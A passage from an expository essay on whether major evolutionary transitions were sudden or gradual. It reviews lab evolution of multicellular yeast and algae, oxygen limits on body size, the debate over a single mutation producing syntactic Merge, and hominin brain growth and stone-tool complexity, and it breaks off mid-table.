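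Slime moulds whose cells gather from different places have existed for more than 400 million years without becoming complex, which Ratcliff and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single-cell stage. Snowflake yeast are not full evolutionary individuals by West and colleagues' standard. They have little internal conflict, but their cells do not depend on each other, because a cell that breaks off alone can still found a new cluster.

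### Yeast that clump

Pentz and colleagues compared snowflake yeast with yeast that clump to test whether the way a group forms affects how it evolves. The clumping strain had an active gene, FLO1, that makes cells stick to any yeast they touch. The team evolved 20 populations of each kind for 24 weeks, selecting every day for fast growth and then for fast sinking. They then made the evolved yeast compete with their ancestors.

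| | Snowflake yeast | Clumping yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking speed compared with the ancestor | 1.3 times | 12 times |
| Advantage over the ancestor during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over the ancestor during sinking | 28% | 3% (could be chance) |

The clumping yeast sank 12 times faster when tested alone, but this hardly helped them compete against their ancestors, because evolved and ancestral cells stuck to each other and sank together. Selection could therefore improve clumping yeast mainly as individual cells, while it improved snowflake yeast mainly as groups.

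In all five complex lineages, cells stay together after dividing. Habitat could explain this pattern, because species that form groups this way have evolved more often in water, while species whose cells gather have evolved more often on land. The experiment removes that difference in habitat, so it is good evidence that the way groups form matters. One disadvantage of staying together is that a useful new mutation starts out in only a few clusters, so it is more likely to be lost by chance.

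### A thousand days of sinking

*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the first 600 days of an experiment that began in 2018. The yeast lacked ACE2 from the start and so already grew in clusters, and the experiment tested how those clusters would evolve. Each population grew for 24 hours in a shaken tube. The researchers then moved 1.5 millilitres into a smaller tube, waited three minutes, discarded the top 1.45 millilitres and put the rest into fresh food. When a population began to sink in under a minute, they cut the wait to 30 seconds to keep selecting for larger clusters.

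Of the 15 populations, five had a defect that stopped them from using oxygen, five had to use it, and five could live either way. Only the five that could not use oxygen produced clusters visible to the naked eye. The average radius of their clusters rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to about 450,000. Cluster volume doubled roughly 14 times over 3,000 generations, or once every 210 generations on average.

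A cluster this large has to hold together, but in the ancestor, one broken link splits the cluster. The cells first became longer, going from 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as they were wide. Longer cells leave more space between branches, so pressure builds up more slowly. Later, the branches began to wrap around each other, and the tangle held a branch in place even if one of its links broke. The links between cells also became thicker. The clusters began about 100 times weaker than gelatin and ended up as strong and tough as wood.

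Size did not increase evenly with cell length. While the clusters were still microscopic, their size roughly followed this line:

radius in micrometres = 41.1 × (cell length ÷ cell width) − 27.8

For cells 2.7 times as long as wide, the line predicts a cluster radius of about 83 micrometres. The actual average was 434 micrometres, which gives about 140 times the predicted volume. The change came at a threshold ratio of around 2.5, and the team reproduced it by deleting genes that affect cell shape and the strength of the links between cells. Strains below that ratio stayed microscopic, while one with a ratio of 3.7 formed large clusters.

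In National Geographic's *Evolving globs of yeast may unlock mysteries of multicellular life*, the palaeontologist Andy Knoll, who was not involved in the work, said the real question was how to get stable clusters of hundreds of thousands of cells. Tangled branches are one answer, at least for organisms whose cells are permanently linked.

*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the populations to day 1,000, or about 5,000 generations. Within 50 days, yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two dominated all ten populations, and they stayed dominant for the next 950 days. This was surprising because yeast with doubled genomes usually return to two sets within a few hundred generations. Doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the team built yeast with doubled genomes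 and mixed them with ordinary snowflakes, the doubled yeast's share rose from 53 to 82 per cent in three days.

The genome duplication was also a jump, but it explains only part of the result. In the first 50 days, it accounted for most of the growth of the clusters kept without oxygen, but it accounted for little of their later growth. Those populations later gained and lost individual chromosomes, and some of these changes helped their clusters become visible to the naked eye. Tong and colleagues classify their samples from day 400 as microscopic and those from day 600 as macroscopic, except for one line that still had small clusters. Bozdag and colleagues, using population averages, counted all five lines as macroscopic by then. The 20,000-fold increase therefore took roughly 400 to 600 transfers, with the genome duplication near the beginning and the tangling near the end.

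### Predators and algae

Yeast may have been recovering an old ability, since they belong to the fungi, many of which are multicellular. *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, has no multicellular ancestors. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) exposed five populations of this alga to *Paramecium*, a single-celled filter-feeding predator that can't swallow large prey. After 50 weeks, or about 750 generations, two of the five populations had evolved multicellular clusters, while none of the control populations had.

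The clusters typically reached only about four to six cells. In some strains, they formed because daughter cells stayed inside the mother's cell wall, and the offspring were often clusters too. In others, loose cells got caught in the jelly around a cluster. The strains kept forming clusters in these ways for four years without predators, so the change was hereditary. In a test with a different predator, single-celled strains lost about 2.5 times as large a share of their population as multicellular ones.

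Part of this ability predated the experiment. Ordinary *Chlamydomonas* forms temporary clusters under some conditions, including when certain predators are present. During the experiment, the algae evolved a form that stayed clustered.

Other experiments had mixed results. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that a dairy yeast, whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago, formed clusters after only ten rounds of selection.

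| Organism | Selection | Populations that evolved clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | Sinking | 10 of 10 |
| Dairy yeast | Sinking | 10 of 10 |
| *Chlorella*, a green alga | Predator | About 70% |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Predator | 2 of 5 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Sinking | 1 of 10 |

Herron and colleagues add that multicellularity must have failed to evolve in many experiments with microbes. Even so, they think earlier biologists may have been right to call it a "minor major transition".

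### A living series

*Chlamydomonas* belongs to the volvocine algae, a group of about 50 freshwater species. *Phylotranscriptomics points to multiple independent origins of multicellularity and cellular differentiation* (Lindsey, Rosenzweig and Herron, 2021) reports that these species range from one cell to about 50,000. *Tetrabaena* has four identical cells. *Gonium* is a flat or slightly curved plate of 8 to 32 cells. *Pleodorina* is a ball in which some cells only swim, while the rest swim and later reproduce. *Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 small cells that only swim and 12 to 16 large cells that only reproduce.

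Each of these is a working organism, so a lineage could have passed through similar stages without a jump. In 2005, David Kirk divided the route from a *Chlamydomonas*-like cell to *Volvox carteri* into 12 steps. Early steps include keeping cells connected and controlling their number genetically. Later steps include a larger body, sterile cells and unequal cell divisions. The species at both ends have similar genome sizes and similar numbers of protein-coding genes (Umen 2020, *Volvox and volvocine green algae*). This suggests that evolution mostly put existing genes to new uses.

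*Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* (Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) estimates when the steps happened and finds an order close to Kirk's.

| Stage | Best estimate (million years ago) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Last single-celled ancestor of all the multicellular species | 298 | 349–237 |
| Multicellular ancestor of *Gonium* and *Volvox* | 247 | 297–190 |
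| Larger, ball-shaped bodies | 228 | 279–175 |
| Cells that specialize in reproduction, in the line to *Volvox carteri* | 129 | 166–98 |

By the best estimates, specialized reproductive cells evolved 118 million years after the multicellular ancestor, but the ranges on those dates alone allow a gap of anywhere from about 24 to 199 million years. No reliable volvocine fossils exist, so the team calibrated its clock with fossils of other algae and land plants. It tried four versions of the clock, and one made the main volvocine branches about 130 million years younger. That version must also bring the stages closer together, because moving every stage by the same amount would date the specialized reproductive cells to the present day. Tests against the fossils did not clearly favour any of the four versions.

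The algae did not evolve steadily from one stage to the next, either. Lindsey and colleagues infer that multicellularity evolved twice in the group and that sterile cells evolved five times and disappeared once. *Gonium* is not an ancestor of *Volvox*; it has been evolving for just as long and has done well without dividing work among its cells.

### The wait for large bodies

The fossil record seems to show a much longer delay before large organisms appeared. Fossils that may be multicellular red algae are about 1.6 billion years old. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Libby and colleagues, 2021) reports that eukaryotes measuring millimetres to centimetres had spread across the oceans by 635 million years ago, and the oldest animal fossils are younger still. The delay is therefore about a billion years, or around 400 million if we count only firmly identified red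 algae, the oldest of which lived about 1.05 billion years ago.

Neither figure measures how long it took to turn a cluster into an animal. Red algae and animals became multicellular separately, and nobody knows when the ancestors of animals first formed clusters. They may have done so late and then changed quickly, or they may have lived as small, soft clusters for a very long time without leaving a trace, as the volvocine algae seem to have done. The delay does show that multicellularity did not always lead quickly to large bodies.

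The leading explanation is that oxygen limited body size. In an organism without blood vessels or anything similar, oxygen has to seep in from the surface, so thicker bodies need more of it in the surrounding water. Oxygen levels rose between about 800 and 550 million years ago, around the time large organisms spread. On this view, every increase in oxygen should have allowed larger bodies.

Bozdag and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by selecting snowflake yeast for size at different oxygen levels. They ran five populations under each condition for 145 days, or about 800 generations.

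| Yeast | Oxygen available (share of today's level) | Change in average size |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot use oxygen | 0% | +93% |
| Can use oxygen or ferment | about 25% | +37% |
| Must use oxygen | about 24% | +9% (could be chance) |
| Must use oxygen | about 72% | +97% |

Having some oxygen limited size more than having none. The team then built large and small strains and made them compete. The large strain won when there was no oxygen or plenty of it, and the small strain won at intermediate levels.

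The reason is that respiration yields much more growth than fermentation, but only cells near the surface can respire when oxygen is scarce. In the team's mathematical model, the depth that oxygen reaches rises with the square root of its concentration. It is roughly 35 micrometres at today's level and 3.5 micrometres at 1 per cent of that. For a ball of cells with radius *r* and an oxygen depth of *d*,

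share of cells that can respire = 1 − (1 − *d*/*r*)³

At 1 per cent of today's oxygen, about 73 per cent of the cells in a ball with a radius of 10 micrometres can respire, but only 10 per cent can in a ball with a radius of 100 micrometres. The model assumes that respiring cells grow 6.8 times as fast as fermenting ones, so the small ball grows more than three times as fast as the large one. Without oxygen, both would grow at the same rate, and the large one would keep whatever advantage its size brings.

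If the model is right, low oxygen not only limited how large organisms could become but also favoured small ones through much of the period before large organisms spread. But the experiment found this effect at about a quarter of today's oxygen level, while the ancient level may have been below 1 per cent. The claim about the ancient period therefore depends on the model, which predicts the effect at levels between 0.0001 and 1 per cent. That prediction holds when the team varies the model's assumptions widely, but nobody has tested yeast at those levels.

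Oxygen is probably not the whole explanation. Large, sturdy bodies generally need specialized cells, including some that carry food and oxygen inwards, and those cells had to evolve. Bozdag and colleagues suggest that size and specialization may have driven each other, because larger bodies gain more from transport cells. Pentz and colleagues raise the possibility that only a few single-celled ancestors already had the abilities from which different cell types could evolve. The ancestors' biology may therefore have determined which lineages could evolve large bodies once oxygen made them worthwhile.

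### Selection in a test tube

The experimenters chose what to select for and selected for it very strongly every day, which doesn't happen in any pond. Bozdag and colleagues say that settling is not meant to imitate any particular natural condition. The choice of what to select for clearly affected the results. When Tong and colleagues took yeast from day 1,000 and favoured small clusters instead, 22 of 40 populations lost DNA within 70 days, and nine of those returned to about their original genome size. A natural population whose predators come and go might gain and lose clusters in the same way.

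The *Chlamydomonas* experiment partly answers this objection because filter-feeding predators are common in lakes and ponds. But predation produced clusters less reliably than selection for sinking did in yeast. The laboratory speeds are therefore best read as how fast multicellularity can evolve when selection is strong and steady, and it probably evolved more slowly in nature. Still, selection could not have produced clusters in the laboratory if suitable mutations were extraordinarily rare. Together with the dozens of natural origins, this makes it very unlikely that simple multicellularity was a hard step.

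No complex body has evolved in the laboratory. After 1,000 days, the yeast still had no division of labour between cell types. We can infer little from this about how hard that step is, because the experiment was short. If volvocine algae had only ten generations a year, they would have gone through more than a billion generations in the 118 million years before *Volvox*'s ancestors had specialized reproductive cells. The yeast have had about 5,000. The daily selection also favours growth and sinking, and a cluster can improve at both for a long time without specialized cells.

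In the transition to multicellularity, cells formed clusters quickly, and a single mutation could start the process. Specialized cells and large bodies probably took much longer to evolve, but this is less certain. Biologists have evolved clusters many times in the laboratory, but for the later steps they still depend on uncertain molecular clocks and a patchy fossil record.

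## Whether language could have appeared in one step

One mutation can turn single-celled yeast into clusters. Some linguists think that one mutation also gave humans language, which would make language a sudden gain too. The idea is hard to test because no living species has a simpler version of human language, spoken words leave no fossils, and nobody can rerun the evolution of language in the lab. The case for a single step therefore depends heavily on what language is. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick made that case in most detail in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*.

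### Merge

Berwick and Chomsky reduce syntax, the part of language that combines words into sentences, to one operation called Merge. It joins two items into a set, and it can then join that set to something else. The sentence *boys ate the apples* takes three steps:

1. *the* and *apples* give {the, apples}
2. *ate* and {the, apples} give {ate, {the, apples}}
3. *boys* and {ate, {the, apples}} give {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}

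Since Merge can always apply again to its own result, a limited vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences.

The sets record which words belong together, and this affects meaning even when the words and their order stay the same. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, gives the example *Emma saw the pirate with binoculars*. If *with binoculars* joins *the pirate*, the pirate has the binoculars, but if it joins *saw the pirate*, Emma has them.

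Merge can also reuse an item that is already inside a set. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) illustrates this with *guess what boys eat*. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then joins *what* to the whole set, which gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the first *what*, but listeners understand it in both places, as the question word and as the thing eaten. Linguists call this internal Merge, and the joining of two separate items external Merge.

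### The single-step argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Merge is the core of human syntax, and no other species has it.
2. An individual either has Merge or lacks it, so no half-version could have come first.
3. Merge appeared within a short time, between the first anatomically modern humans about 200,000 years ago and their migration out of Africa about 60,000 years ago.
4. Therefore a single mutation, which slightly rewired the brain, produced Merge.

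Bolhuis and colleagues add that Merge seems to be the same in everyone. A child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would readily learn the local Eskimo-Aleut language, and no one has confirmed any difference between populations in how well children learn a first language. They infer from this uniformity that Merge had a recent and rapid origin. But the uniformity only shows that all living people inherited the capacity from common ancestors. All living eukaryotes also inherited a nucleus, whose parts may have taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

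They also point out that evolution can be fast, as with the beaks of Galápagos finches or the ability of adults in dairying societies to digest milk. This makes a recent origin more believable but weakens the case for a single mutation. If natural selection can change a population within a few generations, 100,000 years is enough time for many successive changes, so the examples fit rapid accumulation at least as well as a single step.

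Bolhuis and colleagues propose that a sudden event added Merge to a brain that was already nearly ready for language, a more limited claim than people sometimes attribute to them. They presume that nearly all the other machinery of language is much older. The ability to hear the difference between *b* and *p*, for instance, may be common to mammals. They also call their account of syntax "far from being established."

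### Half of Merge

Berwick and Chomsky wrote in their book that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to describe without having a simple origin. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Addition is easy to define, for example, but a calculator needs many parts to do it. Likewise, we can infer little from the definition of Merge about how many changes to the brain it required. They add that half of counting or half of walking upright is hard to imagine, yet nobody concludes that a single mutation produced either.

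Martins and Boeckx also sketch a possible history in two steps, but only to illustrate that the form of an operation does not determine its history. External Merge could have come first and internal Merge later, perhaps thousands of years later, because some sentences strain memory more than others. In *the cat the dog chased escaped*, the link between *dog* and *chased* sits inside the link between *cat* and *escaped*. Swiss German also allows links that cross, which take more memory to track.

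Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, agree that simplicity of description need not match the number of evolutionary steps, and that many steps came before Merge. But they insist that Merge itself, the joining of two items into a set, arrived all at once. They argue that external Merge is Merge with the added condition that the two items be separate, and internal Merge is Merge with the condition that one item be inside the other. Both are therefore more complicated than plain Merge, so a history that starts with them adds unnecessary steps. They also deny that internal Merge is a late addition for difficult sentences, since linguists use it to analyse sentences as ordinary as *where are you going*.

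This reply weakens the two-step proposal but does not show that language appeared in one step. It relies on the inference that the version with the shortest description is the most likely to have evolved first, which both sides had just agreed to distrust. For example, "multiply any two whole numbers" is a shorter rule than "multiply any two whole numbers up to 12", but children learn the times tables first.

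*Minimalism in the Light of Biology*, another critique, divides Merge differently, into the abilities to join items two at a time, repeat that operation without limit, and move an item to a new position. A lineage could have had the first ability without the other two.

Palazzolo focuses on the claim that syntax has no limit. Nobody produces infinitely long sentences, and people lose track of very complicated ones, so linguists who call syntax unbounded mean that it would have no limit if memory and attention had none. Palazzolo objects that these linguists hold animals to a stricter standard by judging them on the calls they actually make. An unlimited ability could also develop from a limited one. On one account of how people learn numbers, for example, counting develops from an ability to keep track of a few objects.

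Natural selection could act only on the sentences our ancestors actually used, all of which were finite. An ancestor who could join words only two or three layers deep would already have benefited. This seems the best answer to the claim that Merge has no half-version because nothing can be half-infinite.

The evidence for such an ancestor is thin. Japanese tits, a songbird, combine an alarm call with a call that means roughly "come here". They respond to the pair when both calls come from one loudspeaker, but not when they come from two loudspeakers about 10 metres apart, so they seem to treat the pair as a unit. Yet a pair of calls need not have the layered structure of a sentence. Palazzolo does not claim that any animal's calls are the forerunner of syntax.

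### One large mutation or several smaller ones

Berwick and Chomsky also argue that there was too little time for more than one mutation. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested this mathematically while accepting the other assumptions. They allowed about 100,000 years, or 3,300 to 4,000 generations. Genetic evidence suggests an effective population (roughly, the number of people who contributed to later generations) of at most 10,000 to 15,000. They used 1,500 in their main simulation because hunter-gatherers mostly have children within groups of about that size.

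Most new mutations disappear, including useful ones, because the first carrier may have no surviving children or may not pass the mutation on. The chance that a mutation instead spreads to the whole population is its fixation probability. If carriers leave a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than other people, and *N* is the population size, de Boer and colleagues' formula for a mutation that starts as a single copy is

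fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))) ÷ (1 − e^(−4*Ns*/(2 + *s*)))

For an advantage of 10 per cent in a population of 1,500, the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so population size hardly matters unless the advantage is tiny. The usual textbook rule puts the fixation probability at about twice the advantage when the advantage is small. This formula gives about half that because it assumes more random variation in how many offspring people have. The difference largely cancels out when we compare one mutation with another.

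A large mutation is more likely to spread, but it first has to occur. Theory suggests that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which each further increase in size makes a mutation rarer by the same factor. De Boer and colleagues set the average advantage at 1/30, so the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). Their two formulas give these figures:

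| Advantage | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 33% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of surviving offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 per cent, but mutations that at least double the number are more than 500 billion times rarer.

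The team then simulated the alternative, adding up random mutations that had spread and stopping when their combined advantage reached 100 per cent. Under these assumptions, the average successful mutation adds about 6.5 per cent, so it takes about 16 of them. Nearly every run included at least one larger mutation, with an advantage of 10 to 40 per cent. Smaller mutations take longer to spread, but several can spread at once, and if one dies out, a similar one may appear later.

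The average of 1/30 is a weak point because it comes from a small set of experiments on a virus. Those experiments gave averages between 1/53 and 1/37, and the team chose a higher figure to avoid a bias against large mutations. But even if the average were 1/10, only one in 22,000 beneficial mutations would double the number of offspring, so the general result does not depend on the exact average.

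It depends much more on how useful Merge was. De Boer and colleagues assume that a single mutation for Merge must have brought an enormous advantage, but a smaller one would have been enough for the mutation to spread. If the number of carriers grew by 10 per cent per generation, it would multiply nearly 14,000-fold in 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. That could take a mutation from one carrier to most of a population of 1,500. Advantages that large are not especially rare in the model. The calculation is therefore much weaker evidence against a single mutation with a moderate benefit than against one with a huge benefit.

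The model also cannot show whether Merge could exist in partial form. It measures only numbers of offspring and assumes that partial improvements were available and useful. Anyone who thinks Merge cannot be divided will reject that assumption. De Boer and colleagues conclude only that evolutionary reasoning provides no independent support for a single mutation. They concede that such a mutation would have spread easily if it had occurred.

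Merge would have been far less likely to spread if it was useful only for talking to other people who had it, because the first carrier would have gained nothing. Chomsky avoids this problem by arguing that Merge first improved private thought. Gradual accounts usually give communication a larger role, so they have to explain how the first carriers benefited.

### Useful grammars along the way

In an early defence of the gradual evolution of language, the psychologists Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that a speaker with a slightly better grammar could have been understood by others, especially by relatives who shared the mutation. Listeners can often work out what someone means without knowing the grammar, as with *skid crash hospital*. If this took effort, selection would have favoured listeners whose brains did it automatically.

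Pinker and Bloom accept that many individual rules of grammar are all-or-nothing. They argue that a mutation could not have produced a whole grammar but could have given a child one more rule than its parents had. Each rule would be a small jump, but the whole grammar would accumulate slowly. They cite pidgins (simplified languages that develop between groups with no common language), the speech of young children and tourists, and newspaper headlines as evidence that simpler grammars work. These examples all come from people with modern brains, so they show that a partial grammar is useful but don't show that our ancestors had one.

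Pinker and Bloom also describe a computer simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that applies even if a partial version of Merge would have been useless. Hinton and Nowlan imagined a brain circuit with 20 connections, each with two possible settings. The circuit brings no benefit until all 20 settings are right. If genes fix every setting at random, about one individual in a million (2^20) has the working circuit.

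Now suppose genes fix ten of the connections and each individual tries settings for the other ten during its life. About one individual in 1,000 (2^10) inherits ten correct settings. Each of its guesses at the other ten also has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, so it has a 62 per cent chance of finding the full combination in 1,000 tries. A descendant that inherits 15 correct settings has five to find, which takes 32 guesses on average. Individuals that inherit more correct settings now have an advantage, so selection can add the settings gradually.

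An all-or-nothing ability can therefore evolve through gradual genetic change. But the simulation only works if individuals recognize and keep the right combination when they find it, and nobody knows whether our ancestors could have learned any part of Merge this way.

### Several capacities with separate histories

Recent accounts of gradual language evolution cover more than grammar. In *What enables human language?* (2025), Arnon, Carmel and colleagues treat language as a combination of several capacities that evolved at different times, including learning to produce new sounds, organizing signals into structures, and wanting to share information with others. Some of these capacities are widespread among animals. Songbirds, some bats, whales and elephants learn new sounds, while other primates do so only to a very limited extent.

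Research on the gene FOXP2 shows why biologists have become wary of explaining language by a single cause. In 2001, researchers found that a rare mutation in the gene disrupted speech across three generations of one family, which made FOXP2 seem a good candidate for a language gene. But fish, birds and reptiles have versions of it too, and reducing its activity in part of a young zebra finch's brain interferes with how the bird learns to sing. Two changes to the human version arose after our lineage split from the chimpanzees' and before it split from the Neanderthals'. Arnon and colleagues stress that no single genetic change is enough to produce a brain that can learn new sounds, and Chomsky's side agrees that FOXP2 is not *the* gene for language.

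Culture also builds some of the structure of language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had each invented their own gestures at home came together in the mid-1980s and created a new sign language. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, the first signers typically showed the bouncing and the downward movement in a single gesture. Later groups, who learned the language from them, typically used separate signs that they could recombine. This shift took a few decades at most and required no genetic change. However, children who invent gestures alone combine them in a consistent order, so part of the capacity must come from biology.

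Genetic evidence also points to many small contributions to language. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) examines stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the split from chimpanzees but before the split from Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome and mostly control when genes are active. Among 350 children, common genetic variants elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the differences in how well they repeated spoken sentences. Adding the variants in the fast-changing regions raised this to 7.7 per cent. The regions showed no link to non-verbal intelligence. Larger samples showed smaller effects in the same direction.

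This suggests that some of the genetic basis for language is over half a million years old, but the study could not have detected a mutation for Merge. The study compares people who differ from one another, and a mutation that everyone has would not explain those differences.

Arnon and colleagues concede that the complete language system may be recent even if its parts are old. *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language* argues in response that a list of parts does not explain how they came to work together. A speaker has to combine grammar, memory and a sense of the listener's intentions from moment to moment. If one late change made that possible, language could have begun suddenly after its parts had evolved gradually over a long time. Biologists similarly disagree about whether the eukaryotic cell crossed a threshold after slowly acquiring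 its genes.

### What the dates show

Bolhuis and colleagues dated language to between 70,000 and 100,000 years ago, mainly from the age of the oldest symbolic objects. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) put it earlier in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*. They reason that if every human population has language, the capacity for it must have existed before the first populations separated. Otherwise, we would expect to find populations without language, or with something quite different from it.

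A combined analysis of 15 genetic studies dates the split between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and other humans to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The individual estimates vary widely, with upper limits between 110,000 and 210,000 years ago and lower limits between 53,000 and 178,000.

The capacity for language existed by 135,000 years ago at the latest on this estimate, but Miyagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the date does not show when language appeared. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the capacity could not have spread between populations after they split. A highly advantageous mutation could have spread if the populations occasionally interbred, so those who think such a mutation produced language have the least reason to treat 135,000 years as a firm limit.

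The date shows even less about speed. To know how long the capacity took to evolve, we would also need to know when it began evolving, which is the main point in dispute. Miyagawa and colleagues put the first anatomically modern humans at about 230,000 years ago. If nothing relevant to syntax happened before then, the capacity evolved within 95,000 years, or about 3,800 generations of 25 years. If it began evolving around the time of the split from Neanderthals, it had 465,000 years, or about 18,600 generations.

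Language could also be older than that split. Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue in *On the antiquity of language* that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language, which would make language at least half a million years old. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that anatomy suited to speech does not prove that Neanderthals used language. Arnon and colleagues favour a timescale of hundreds of thousands of years, and perhaps millions. An early date makes a sequence of steps more plausible, but a single mutation could have happened half a million years ago as easily as 80,000 years ago.

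### Small changes with large effects

Both sides accept that a small change in syntax could have had large effects. Pinker and Bloom repeat, without disputing it, Chomsky's observation that a minor change to one principle can alter a whole language. For example, someone with a vocabulary of 1,000 words who can join only two different words can form 499,500 pairs. If that person can also join each pair to a third word, they can form about 500 million combinations, and each further word joined this way multiplies the total by roughly another thousand. Most of these combinations would be nonsense, but even if only a tiny fraction were useful, the gain would be great.

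The effects of language could therefore have come quickly even if the ability to join words grew one layer at a time. In the terms used earlier, that would be a threshold, not a jump. One mutation could also have added the last layer, or removed the limit on layers, after the other abilities had evolved over a long period.

Both sides accept a long preparation, so the evidence is clearly against one mutation having created all of language. The narrower claim, that one mutation completed syntax, remains possible but has little positive support. The best argument for it is that Merge cannot be divided, but limited forms of joining are at least conceivable. Genetics may eventually provide a test. If a single mutation produced Merge after our lineage split from the Neanderthals', it should be among the changes that almost all living people share and Neanderthals lacked. Biologists already have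 a catalogue of those changes, and Martins and Boeckx think it unlikely that any of them directly produced a mental operation.

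## Brains, tools and culture in the human lineage

Researchers can trace the evolution of brains and tools much more directly than that of syntax, because skulls and stone tools survive. Brain size, toolmaking and symbolic behaviour (such as wearing beads or engraving patterns) changed at different paces, so whether the rise of humans looks sudden depends on which of them we examine.

### How brains grew

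Hominins are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins at around 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes. Our species' brains averaged 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, about four times as large, and have shrunk a little since. Most of the growth was fairly recent. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus*, an early group of hominins, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals about three million years later.

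Human ancestors' brains grew from 450 to 1,500 millilitres over three million years. That is an average of about 0.001 per cent per generation, or less than a hundredth of a millilitre, so tiny steps would have been enough. But the average doesn't show whether growth was even, and biologists have long disagreed about that. Some think brains grew steadily, while others think they grew mainly when new species branched off, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium.

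Average brain size can rise from one species to the next whether brains grow within species or only when new species branch off. To tell which happened, a biologist has to look at how skulls changed within each species. Suppose three species followed one another. If brains grew only at branching, the first species might stay at 500 millilitres throughout its existence, the second at 700 and the third at 900. If brains grew within species, the first might go from 500 to 600, the second from 600 to 750 and the third from 750 to 950.

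Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed brain volumes from 285 fossil individuals. They compared each individual with its species' average, and the species with each other, adjusting for body size and evolutionary relationships. Many of the dates, species labels and relationships are uncertain, so they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible combinations.

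Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later ones. The trend was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *Homo sapiens* and steepest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had branched did not help predict brain size, though it should have if brains grew mainly when lineages branched. Species with larger bodies had larger brains, and the team think that increases in body size when new species formed helped preserve earlier gains. They conclude that brains grew relative to bodies entirely through ordinary change within populations.

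Of the 285 individuals, 184 had no estimate of body mass. The team filled in most of the missing values by drawing at random from the range for similar fossils. The main result held when they filled in the values in other ways and when they classified disputed fossils differently.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* nevertheless argues that brain growth was uneven, because brain size often stayed the same for long periods, both within regions and across the whole Old World. The two findings are compatible, because a line fitted through all of a species' skulls would slope upwards even if the species lasted 500,000 years and its brain grew only in the last 100,000. Such a burst would still have taken about 4,000 generations.

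Brain growth also seems to have accelerated. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) compared four models of how hominin brains grew relative to body size. The best fit was an accelerating trend towards larger brains. Some lineages did not follow it, including *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 millilitres, yet it made sophisticated tools, so brain size is an unreliable guide to what a hominin could do.

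### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone tools are more direct evidence of ability. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used them to look for the beginning of cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent. They counted the distinct steps in making a tool. For example, a flake from Ethiopia about 2.6 million years old took three steps: holding a stone in the hand, striking it with another stone and turning it between blows.

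They also needed to know how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture. For this baseline they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, and stones that people had worked at random or without experience. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, describes some of these cases. Chimpanzees crack nuts in two steps, with a hammer and an anvil. One group takes six steps to make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites, including fraying the end, splitting the stick and stripping off leaves. In an experiment with random flaking, the toolmaker struck flakes from any suitable edge without planning a final shape. This produced sequences of up to five steps and some objects resembling hand-axes.

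Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* give these ranges from the 2024 study:

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
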